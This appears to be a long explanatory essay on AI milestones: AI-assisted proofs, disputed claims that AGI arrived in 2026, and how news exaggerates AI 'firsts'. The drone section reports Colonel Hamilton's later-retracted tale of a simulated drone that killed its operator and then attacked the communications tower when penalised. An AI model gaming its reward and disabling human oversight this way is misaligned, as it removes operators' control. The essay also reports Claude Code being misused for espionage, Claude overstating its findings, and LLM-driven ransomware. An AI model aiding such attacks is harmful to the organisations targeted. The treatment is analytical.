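The unit distance disproof appears to count as solved by AI. Navier–Stokes probably does too, because OpenAI's staff managed the agents heavily but, according to the company, gave them only the agents' own intermediate results. The Riemann proof does not, because Alpöge chose which ideas to combine, so "solved with AI" is a safer description. Claude's failure in the summer is some evidence that this choice mattered, though the model may have improved since, and OpenAI's October result did not exist then.

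This standard is stricter than the one mathematicians apply to each other. A doctoral student gets credit for a theorem even if an adviser proposed the problem and the line of attack. By that custom, Claude solved the Riemann hypothesis with expert guidance. I would use the strict standard for claims about what AI can do alone, and the mathematicians' standard for deciding who deserves praise.

### The Fields medallists' objection

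On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI can solve major problems. They objected that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks, because mathematicians value a solution chiefly as a sign that somebody has understood something. In the past, a person usually had to understand a great problem to solve it, but AI can now produce a proof without any human understanding.

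In the Navier–Stokes race, Buckmaster had planned to spend weeks making the proofs readable, but he released them early because of rumours. He apologised that the Euler paper "can only be described as AI slop".

Hales, writing on Tao's blog in October, said that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science. For that purpose, a checked proof is valuable even if nobody has digested it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the idea of translating the whole subject into Lean, but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

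On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. The new version passed the same checks, but the proof is still hard to understand. Rubinstein has used three AI models to help write a guide for human readers. The 265-page draft of 22 November derives the hypothesis from thirteen intermediate claims, none of which it proves outright.

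## The arrival of artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no generally accepted definition, so nobody can settle by computer a claim that it has arrived. Computers could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 because the hypothesis has had a precise statement since 1859. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that the "AGI era" had begun with the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and wrote that AGI had arrived. By the loosest definition that serious researchers defend, it had arrived about three years earlier. Nobody has yet shown that any system meets OpenAI's own definition.

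### What the definitions measure

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a little-noticed 1997 paper on nanotechnology. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently suggested it in the early 2000s to the researcher Ben Goertzel, who needed a name for programs that could handle many kinds of problem. Kahn (2026) recounts this history in the Fortune article *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* "General" at first meant only the opposite of "narrow" and implied no particular level of ability. Most later definitions specify a level, but they differ on which people to compare the machine with, and on which tasks.

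In its 2018 charter, OpenAI used AGI to mean "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Todd's spring 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?* took this to mean that you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, which was clearly not so. The definition doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects, in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. It also depends on AI itself, because work loses much of its market value once software can do it for almost nothing. AI could therefore keep improving and still not reach "most".

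*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates the range of things a system can do from how well it does them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the scale. A general system is "emerging" if it is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better, "competent" if it matches the median skilled adult at most tasks, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it beats everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reaches the virtuoso level but only in a narrow domain. The rating doesn't depend on how a system gets its results, and a system doesn't need a body, though *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that physical skills would make it more general.

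According to Todd, even the 2025 update of the DeepMind paper rated the best systems "emerging AGI". Anyone who dropped the word "emerging" could have announced AGI years ago and cited Google DeepMind, although Morris and colleagues clearly meant that there was a long way to go. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) makes the opposite mistake, reporting that they said current systems had not reached any level of AGI.

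In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues compare the machine with one person instead of a workforce. They say an AGI must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of intelligence test data, and gave each ability 10% of the total score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but 4 out of 10 for working memory and zero for storing new long-term memories. In August 2026 their website still listed only these two models.

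A total like this can mislead, as Hendrycks and colleagues admit. A system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain, and varies the exponent *p* in a formula for the average:

*M*ₚ = ((*x*₁ᵖ + … + *x*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*).

A power mean with *p* = 1 is the ordinary average, and a lower *p* penalises weak abilities more heavily. GPT-5's ten scores give 57% at *p* = 1 and about 49% at *p* = ½. As *p* approaches 0 the result falls to zero, because one of the scores is zero. The same test results can support the claim that GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI or the claim that it is nowhere near, depending on the choice of *p*.

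Google DeepMind's newer proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also lists ten faculties. In Kahn's account, a system would have to reach the human median in all ten, so strength in one could not make up for weakness in another. The comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, rather than the skilled adults used in the 2023 proposal.

The ARC Prize Foundation uses its ARC-AGI tests to measure learning rather than accumulated knowledge. François Chollet, who created the tests, argues that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system picks up new skills. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The current test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, guess the aim,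 work out the rules and plan, and the testers count the moves. About 500 members of the public played the games first to set a human baseline. A top score would show that a system learns games of this sort in no more moves than an ordinary person, which is a much narrower ability than acquiring any human skill.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google does not require human-level performance for AGI. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, he tells Musser that the first large language models were general though barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. He argues that predicting the next word requires grammar and much knowledge about the world, and that a model that has learned to do it can attempt an open-ended set of tasks. In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig of Stanford concluded that AGI was already here.

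| Definition | Comparison | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | People, at most economically valuable work | Nobody has shown it |
| *Levels of AGI* | Skilled adults, at a wide range of non-physical tasks | "Emerging AGI" in the 2025 update |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | One well-educated adult, in ten abilities | GPT-5 at 57% |
| ARC Prize | Ordinary people's efficiency at learning new skills | Human level on its own games, but no claim of AGI |
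| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | None, since breadth is enough | AGI by 2023 |

### Claims from 2023 to March 2026

The 2023 claim that got the most attention came from Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer at the time. In March, Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had found that GPT-4 could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, and thought that it could "reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Critics accused Microsoft of hyping a product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-4 "still flawed, still limited". The paper's wording was fairly cautious and not very different from "emerging AGI", the label DeepMind used later that year, but people remembered the title.

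In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and at about the same time he told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term".

By the spring of 2026, people on X were calling the latest coding models AGI. Todd disagreed, saying the models did not meet the most prominent definitions because they were superhuman at some tasks and worse than almost everyone at others. They could not manage a project that took more than a couple of days, often failed at simple web navigation, learned nothing lasting from experience, and were weaker than human experts at original research. Parts of that list soon went out of date. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, and in September Astra could navigate web pages and spreadsheets.

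Huang made his first claim in March 2026, on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman proposed an unusual test, whether an AI could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion, and asked if that might happen within five to twenty years. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI." He then pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable. Later in the conversation he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. Kahn notes that the test is narrower than most definitions of AGI, since a person needs only some human abilities to build a successful business. Huang's answer applies to Fridman's test and is of little use to anyone who wants to know about general intelligence.

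### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at a press briefing, then said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". He was most impressed by Astra's skill at operating a computer through the screen, as a person does, because an AI can't use most software any other way.

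Brockman had been vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said the decisive model might be Astra, the one before it or the one after, but that somewhere in there "we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold". He recalled that people at OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognise, but said "it hasn't played out like that at all".

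OpenAI did not formally declare that it had built AGI, which would once have affected its contract with Microsoft under a clause that is now gone. That evening, the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, already left out the hedges. Within days Huang, whose company sells OpenAI many of its chips, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived", this time without a test.

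On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs the field's conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra with the tests researchers have proposed. The paper starts from the fact that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. There is also no generally accepted test. The proposals include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. The Lovelace Test requires a system to create something its designers can't explain. In the coffee test, which people often attribute to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine enters a stranger's home and makes a pot of coffee. Nils Nilsson's employment test is whether a machine can do people's jobs.

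The comparison found strong evidence for some abilities and none for others. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On four tests of computer use and professional work, it scored between 41.4% (AutomationBench) and 72.6% (OSWorld 2.0). Nobody had tested Astra on some of the other abilities. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

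### The argument for arrival

Anyone who claims that Astra is AGI needs a definition of AGI, a system that meets it, and tests that show that it does. People have raised serious objections to all three.

Neither Brockman nor Huang supplied the definition. Brockman wouldn't need to choose one if Astra passed most people's threshold, but it clearly passes only the loosest definition in the table. Some other standards are so strict that people would fail them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested training a system on the knowledge available in 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, a test nearly everyone would fail. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. Even the ten-ability score has this problem in a milder form. A well-educated person who can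 neither see nor hear could not get above 80%, but nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence.

Other standards are too lenient. The consultancy Forrester decided that AGI had arrived based on a first stage it calls "competent AGI". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes a system at this stage as working "within a specific domain under close supervision", which does not seem general.

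One objection is that people credit Astra with what other systems have done. Days after the launch, many people took OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem as further proof that AGI was here. But a different, more capable internal model had found the solution, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. The AGI Society points out that Astra does not necessarily have all the abilities that several systems have shown between them. Even if every task can be done by some model, there may be no single model that can do them all. The two claims are easy to confuse because models from one company share a brand name and the news reports their results as the progress of "AI".

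OpenAI could get around this in two ways. It could combine the models into one product that passes each task to whichever is best, and make the claim about that product. Or it could rely on its charter, which refers to "systems" in the plural, so a collection of specialized models would qualify on a literal reading, though Goertzel wanted the word "general" to exclude such a collection.

A related dispute is about tools. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the harness, the software around the model that manages its notes and memory. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports independent researchers' warning that the model's record scores owe more to heavy prompt optimisation than to general intelligence. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that people also rely on notebooks, calculators and colleagues. In the spring, Todd had dismissed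 the idea that models needed only the right scaffolding to become AGI, partly because we don't have AGI yet if nobody has built the scaffolding. That was fair at the time, but it works in OpenAI's favour wherever the company has since built the scaffolding. The claim still needs to name the model and harness together as the system.

Critics object that each test measures one part of intelligence. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said that ARC-AGI-3 covers only fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency. ARC Prize agrees. It said at the test's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and after testing Astra it wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." The psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies and a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, thought the result impressive. In remarks quoted in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress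 Toward AGI*, he predicted "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks and said the key question was how robust the new ability is.

The workplace results have a different weakness. The charter requires a system to outperform people, and we can't tell whether 57.9% on a programming test meets that standard until we know what programmers score on the same tasks, which could be lower, perhaps 40%.

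Walsh said he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". One such failure would refute the claim if AGI means matching every human ability. It would matter less under the charter's definition, since an employer can accept a worker who is bad at children's puzzles. Johnson does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no definition stable enough to judge it by. This is a good reason to call the claim unproven, but it doesn't show that the claim is false, because that would also require a definition.

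The most promising version of the argument uses ARC Prize's definition, because Astra matched people's efficiency at learning something new. But it did so in small games with fixed rules, and nobody has yet published evidence that it can do the same for any skill a person can learn.

### Measured claims and eras

OpenAI's launch post of 3 September, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores on named tests, which other people can check. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer moves than the median player on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3. Other people can check this claim too, because it specifies the system, the task, the conditions and the people in the comparison.

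Bauschard observes that "We are now in the AGI era" is a historical claim. The smartphone era began with the first smartphone, though it lacked many features of today's phones. People could see that only later, because when an era began depends on what follows. If progress stalled now, historians might remember 2026 as a good year for software. If a far stronger model appeared in 2027, they might date the era from then, or from ChatGPT in 2022. Testing Astra cannot show which of these judgments historians will reach.

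Brockman partly admitted this by describing what people would think when they looked back, so his statement is best read as a forecast. It can hardly turn out false, since it claims only that some feeling is "not unreasonable". It may also help to make itself true, because if investors, schools and governments start to behave as though a new era began in September 2026, historians will have a reason to date it from then.

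### Moving the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often complain that critics keep changing the test. The AI effect gives this complaint some support, and Hendrycks and colleagues call the term AGI "a constantly moving goalpost". Musser writes that the leading laboratories now do the reverse and try to erase the distinction between machines and people.

The Turing test shows why it can be right to change the test for a milestone while keeping the same goal. Turing proposed it in 1950 because he found intelligence too hard to define, and a machine that could converse like a person seemed likely to have many other abilities. In the 1960s a simple program called Eliza, which posed as a psychotherapist and turned people's remarks into questions, persuaded some people that it understood. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman officially passed a live Turing test competition. It had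 almost none of the other abilities people had expected, as anyone could show by asking it to do something else. The test had turned out to be a poor proxy for intelligence.

Critics who revise a criterion after a system meets it are being evasive if they can't name anything the system lacks, or if they name something only after each new success. Hofstadter could be suspected of this when he changed his mind about chess, though he could point to plenty that Deep Blue couldn't do. Marcus has protected himself from the charge better than most, since he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage published ten tasks in advance and said that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

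A second check is whether ordinary people could pass the new test. ARC Prize has kept the same definition of AGI even though it has replaced its benchmark twice as models improved, which looks like moving the goalposts. People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3. The foundation describes its tests as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and AGI, which implies that the gap will have closed when nobody can devise a test of learning that people pass and machines fail.

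ARC-AGI-4 may be harder to defend as a test of human-level general intelligence. According to Bauschard, ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop regards invention as the main remaining gap, and the new version will concentrate on it. The foundation also mentions recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that makes better AI. Most people have never invented a new scientific concept, let alone improved an AI system. A test of those abilities would be worth having, but if ordinary people fail it, a machine's failure wouldn't show that it lacks human-level general intelligence, and critics who claimed otherwise would be moving the goalposts.

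Some people have made the definition of AGI easier to meet. Fridman's billion-dollar company and Forrester's supervised specialist are both easier standards than the one in OpenAI's charter, and an "era" of AGI is easier still. The same checks apply, so an easier definition is a correction if the old one demanded something irrelevant. DeepMind's switch from skilled adults to a sample of the general population may be such a correction, because a person doesn't need a profession to have general intelligence. DeepMind also made the test stricter in another way by requiring all ten faculties. It is harder to think of a defect in the charter that Forrester's definition repairs.

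### A region with no clear edge

Some of the disagreement about whether AGI has arrived can arise in good faith. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, has compared progress towards AGI to driving towards a region with vague borders. While the car is far away, everyone in it agrees that they haven't arrived. They start to argue as they get close, because each has a slightly different border in mind.

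For example, the Stratechery interview opens with a question about whether North Dakota, where Brockman grew up, is part of the Midwest. He said it is. Some Americans would disagree, but hardly anyone disputes that Iowa is in the Midwest or that Oregon isn't.

If each person has their own threshold for AGI, and a fraction *F* of people think today's AI has passed theirs, two people picked at random disagree about whether AGI has arrived with probability 2*F*(1 − *F*). This probability is 18% when 10% of people think AGI has arrived, peaks at 50% when opinion is evenly split, and falls back to 18% when 90% are convinced. Brockman's phrase about crossing "most people's AGI threshold" means that *F* passes one half, where disagreement is greatest. So growing disagreement among experts is not evidence that the word is meaningless, and may be a sign that AI is getting close to AGI.

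The comparison has limits. People also argue more when a company holds a press briefing, whether or not anything has changed. The passengers in Irving's car share one map, whereas definitions of AGI measure different things. A system can be far inside the border for mathematics and well outside it for long-term memory, so the argument could go on for many years while AI improves quickly. Because the border is vague, there may also never be a first AGI, only some early system that was clearly outside the border and some later one that was clearly inside, much as with the discovery of oxygen.

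### Who the term serves

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that the vagueness of the term AGI is useful to the people who promote it, and that its definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of whoever is trying to build it. One of their examples is the leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profit. They think the promise of AGI attracts investment and public money, distracts from present problems, and lets executives avoid accountability. They suggest asking which social or political problems a person who talks about AGI would like to hide.

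The events of September 2026 fit this account quite well. A company president made the claim at a product launch, a major supplier repeated it, and neither defined the term. Information Age reports that Altman himself has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". But a word can refer to something real even when the people using it benefit from it. Drug companies benefit from the word "cure", and some drugs do cure people. Hanna and Bender also wrote that chatbots are proficient only at predicting words from other words, which was already a weak argument in 2025. Whether a model is general depends on what it can do after training, not on whether it learned by predicting words. By late 2026, general-purpose models were writing software, operating computers and solving famous mathematical problems.

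Todd worries about the opposite effect, that insisting we already have AGI makes it sound unimportant, because people see that life has hardly changed. Todd thinks the human level is a natural place to draw a line. An AI with a narrower range than people makes workers more productive, as other tools do, but one that can do nearly everything people can would be more like a huge addition to the workforce. It could also do AI research, which might speed up progress enormously. Goertzel regards the human level as an arbitrary point on the way to something higher. Both could be right, since the human level may be arbitrary as a measure of intelligence and still matter a great deal to an economy made up of humans.

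The best reason to keep the term "AGI" is that several of the world's richest companies say they are building it, and the public needs a word for holding them to that claim. The term works tolerably well for a broad range of capabilities but badly for a precise threshold. For yes-or-no questions, Todd recommends more exact descriptions, such as an AI that can do all of a laboratory's coding, or one that can do most remote jobs at the cost of a skilled person. Others have proposed "transformative AI", for systems that change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and "human-level AI". None of these has caught on so far, and nearly everyone who searches for the subject online still types "AI" or "AGI".

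## How firsts are announced, reported and corrected

Most people learn of an AI first from a news story based on somebody's announcement, and the story often makes a stronger claim than the announcement did. Greg Brockman hedged his remark about the "AGI era", for example, but by that evening a headline had dropped the hedges. Researchers have measured this kind of change in health news, but for AI the best evidence comes from tracing individual claims from the announcement onwards. Three cases are well documented: an Air Force drone that "killed" its operator, the "first AI-powered ransomware", and an espionage campaign that an AI model reportedly ran mostly by itself.

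### Who announces a first, and what they gain

An AI developer that announces a first hopes to impress customers and investors, and it usually holds the records that could confirm or refute the claim. It sometimes publishes those records, as OpenAI did with the unit distance proof, but at other times it only makes a one-sentence statement at a press briefing.

Security firms sell protection against the attacks they discover, so an alarming discovery also advertises their products. They usually publish evidence, though, because other firms need it to spot the same attack. The tone can be oddly cheerful. When ESET, a Slovak antivirus company, interviewed its own researcher Anton Cherepanov about finding the ransomware, the interviewer congratulated him and called the discovery "another benchmark in the age of AI".

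Officials rarely have anything to sell, but they may want to win an argument or a budget, and reporters tend to trust them because of their position. Outside investigators, such as the UN panel that reported on Libya, have no product to promote and usually explain where their evidence came from, though they depend on what the parties let them see. University researchers want the recognition that Merton described. Their evidence is normally in a published paper, which the university's press office then summarises for journalists.

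### From the paper to the press release to the news

The best-known study of this process is *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014). It covers 462 press releases about health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the scientific papers behind them and 668 related news stories.

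Sumner and colleagues counted a press release or news story as exaggerated if it went further than the paper it described. They did not judge whether the claims were true. They looked for more direct advice to readers, stronger claims of cause when the research had found only a correlation, and conclusions about people when the research was on animals, cells or simulations. They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale, on which "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" ranks below "drinking wine increases cancer risk". They coded about a quarter of the material twice, and the two codings agreed 91% of the time.

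| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated, after an exaggerated release | News that exaggerated, after an accurate release | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Conclusions about people from non-human research | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of exaggerated news in the two situations. For causal claims, 81% is odds of about 4.3 to 1 and 18% is about 0.2 to 1, so the ratio is about 20. The ratios are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the last one runs from 15 to 211, but even the lowest plausible values are large. Most of the exaggeration was already in the releases. Sumner and colleagues hold the scientists mainly responsible because they help write the releases and have to approve them.

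The study cannot show that exaggerated releases cause exaggerated news. Some papers may be easy to overstate, so that a press officer and a journalist who never read the release would make the same mistake independently. But there is a lot of other evidence that science reporters work from press releases, so much of the effect is probably causal.

Exaggerated press releases did not clearly get more coverage. Journalists covered 59% of the releases with exaggerated advice and 52% of the others, and the gap was also about seven percentage points for the other two kinds of exaggeration. Differences of that size could be chance, but the confidence intervals also include gains of 20 points or more, so press officers who believe that exaggeration works could still be right.

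Later work from the same group mostly supported the findings. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study on releases from 2014 and 2015 and found the same association. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that universities overstated causal claims in press releases less often after the 2014 study came out. The publicity around that study may have been the reason, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

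*Claims of Causality in Health News* (2019) gives better evidence about cause because it reports a randomised trial. Rachel Adams and colleagues took 312 press releases from nine press offices and randomly assigned some of them more careful wording. News headlines matched the strength of the evidence in 56% of cases when the release was assigned a matching headline and claim, and in 52% when it was not. The difference was small partly because some press officers did not use the assigned wording. When the researchers grouped releases by the wording actually used, the figures were 60% and 32%, but that comparison was no longer random. The careful releases got as much coverage as the others, 55% in both groups.

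These methods are hard to apply to AI firsts, because a company's announcement often has no peer-reviewed paper behind it. Where there is a paper, its own language may be more promotional than it would have been a decade ago. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) counts words that play up qualities such as importance and novelty in the abstracts of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, much faster than in other sciences. Some of those results were novel, so a word count can't show that the claims were false. But if authors boast more in the paper itself, a study like Sumner's, which uses the paper as its baseline, will find less exaggeration in the press release.

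### Cautious news and credulous news

Recent studies of AI news have found less hype than many people expect. Vicsek, Fehér and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, analysed three major US newspapers and found a generally cautious tone. Articles were noticeably more positive when their only source was a company representative discussing the company's own product. The source may have influenced the tone, or reporters may be more likely to use a single source for light product news. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* finds similarly mixed coverage in American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers between 2020 and 2023. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compares regions and finds North American coverage of AI especially negative. Much of this caution may be habit, since North American news is also more negative about other subjects.

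In SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the researcher Felix Simon says journalists tend to take developers' claims at face value, and the journalism professor Marisa Porto says outlets rarely go back to check whether a product worked as described.

Both views can be right, because reporters can be as credulous when they are gloomy about AI as when they are enthusiastic. A reporter who is wary of AI may doubt a company that promises a cure but believe a colonel who describes a deadly rogue drone. The three claims below were all alarming.

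### The drone that killed its operator

In late May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, warned a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London against relying too much on AI. The society published a summary on its website, in which Hamilton describes training a drone in simulation to destroy missile sites for points, while a human operator sometimes told it to hold fire. "So what did it do? It killed the operator." When the trainers penalised that, he said, the drone attacked the tower the operator used to communicate with it. In the quoted remarks, Hamilton did not name a team, date or report.

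Vice ran the story on 1 June and recorded each change it made. At 8:37 p.m. it added quotation marks around "kills" in the headline and stressed that no real person had died. At 12:55 a.m. the next day it added the Air Force's denial that any such simulation had taken place. At 7:30 a.m. it reported Hamilton's admission that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military.

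The correction came about a day after the first headlines, but more than a week after the conference had ended. From the start, the story had described the episode as a simulation, which turned out to be false. Before Hamilton's retraction, the Royal Aeronautical Society had also described it to Vice as a "simulated test". The society knew what Hamilton had said but not what the Air Force had done, so it could not confirm that a simulation had taken place.

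The retraction doesn't prove that the simulation never happened. The Air Force had a reason to deny an embarrassing story, and "we were training it" is an odd way to introduce a hypothetical. But no record of the simulation has appeared in public, and without one nothing supports the original claim. Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible, and it may well be, but an outcome that is only plausible can't count as a first.

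The outlets that covered the story seem to have corrected it quickly. The War Zone, a military news site, added Hamilton's retraction to its original article. The claim lasted longer on social media, and on 5 June PolitiFact was still checking Instagram posts that repeated it. The web address of Vice's corrected article still includes the words "goes rogue kills human operator".

### PromptLock

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. On 26 August 2025 ESET announced "the first known AI-powered ransomware", which it named PromptLock. The program used a freely available language model while it ran. ESET's researchers had found it on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking.

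ESET's announcement (2025) was fairly careful. It said that nobody had seen PromptLock in a real attack and that the program was probably a proof of concept or unfinished. It also listed fingerprints of the files so that other researchers could find them. ESET's press release the next day left the word "known" out of its headline and added that the threat was "very real".

News outlets then dropped more of the limits on the claim. Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* credited the invention to "hackers" in its subheading. TechRadar's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been spotted* kept ESET's caveats in the text but promised in its headline to explain "why we should all be worried". Witts (2025), in *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers*, said the ransomware was found "in the wild", the security industry's phrase for real criminal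 use. ESET had reported the opposite.

Researchers at New York University (NYU) created PromptLock. Md Raz, a doctoral student and lead author of the team's paper, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that the team had uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned of the malware's origin two days after its announcement. ESET updated its post on 3 September, eight days after the announcement, so if NYU's date is right, the company took almost a week to tell its readers.

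The correction reached many, but not all, of the same outlets. CyberScoop and Tom's Hardware, which had both covered the discovery, published new articles. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) added a note dated 5 September to its original article. The same day, Mexico Business News' *ESET Unveils PromptLock* (2025) reported the original claim as news. TechRadar's article still had no correction in February 2026. Raz did not mind the attention, and told CyberScoop that presenting the program as in the wild "really made coverage widespread". Sumner's group found little evidence that exaggeration attracts coverage, but Raz's explanation is believable here, since a criminal weapon is bigger news than a university prototype.

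ESET kept its claim, writing that the samples "represent the first known case of AI-powered ransomware". This is defensible if ransomware means a kind of program, whoever wrote it, but misleading if the word implies a criminal, as most readers would assume. The NYU team also claimed a first, for demonstrating a "fully closed-loop" attack of this type, with several more qualifiers.

SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* points out that there were real criminals to report on. In the same week as ESET's announcement, Anthropic described an extortionist who had used Claude against at least 17 organisations. That case got less attention than it deserved as a rival claim to being first. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig announced another first, this time qualified as "end to end", according to Slashdot's *AI Agent Executes 'First' End-To-End Ransomware Attack*.

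### Anthropic's espionage report

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to spy on companies and government agencies. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) hedges its main claim in four places: the company "believe[d]" that this was the first "documented" case of a "large-scale" cyberattack without "substantial" human intervention.

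The claim depends mostly on Anthropic's estimate that the AI did 80–90% of the work. In the full report, this is a share of "tactical operations", which Anthropic inferred from the speed, number and pattern of requests. In the shorter announcement, it is a share "of the campaign", which is broader. The announcement also softens Claude's failings, saying it made mistakes "occasionally" where the full report says it "frequently overstated findings". Sumner and colleagues found the same kinds of change between papers and press releases.

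Anthropic did not publish the calculation behind its estimate, but the full report gives working times for two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human for five to twenty minutes. Claude's share of the time in both examples was between 86% and 99%, so the estimate is reasonable if it measures hours spent on the attack itself.

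Other measures would give a lower share. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. People also chose every target and approved the most important steps. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon used this way would be semi-autonomous. Klein estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten, but added, "That’s why we said it’s not fully automatic or fully agentic."

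Some reporters missed that distinction. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* described the attacks as "fully AI-orchestrated", even though the article reported doubts about this. CyberScoop's sceptical article opened by saying that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, but that was the number they had targeted. Anthropic also made a mistake, which it corrected after one day. It had written that the AI made thousands of requests per second, instead of thousands in total, often several per second.

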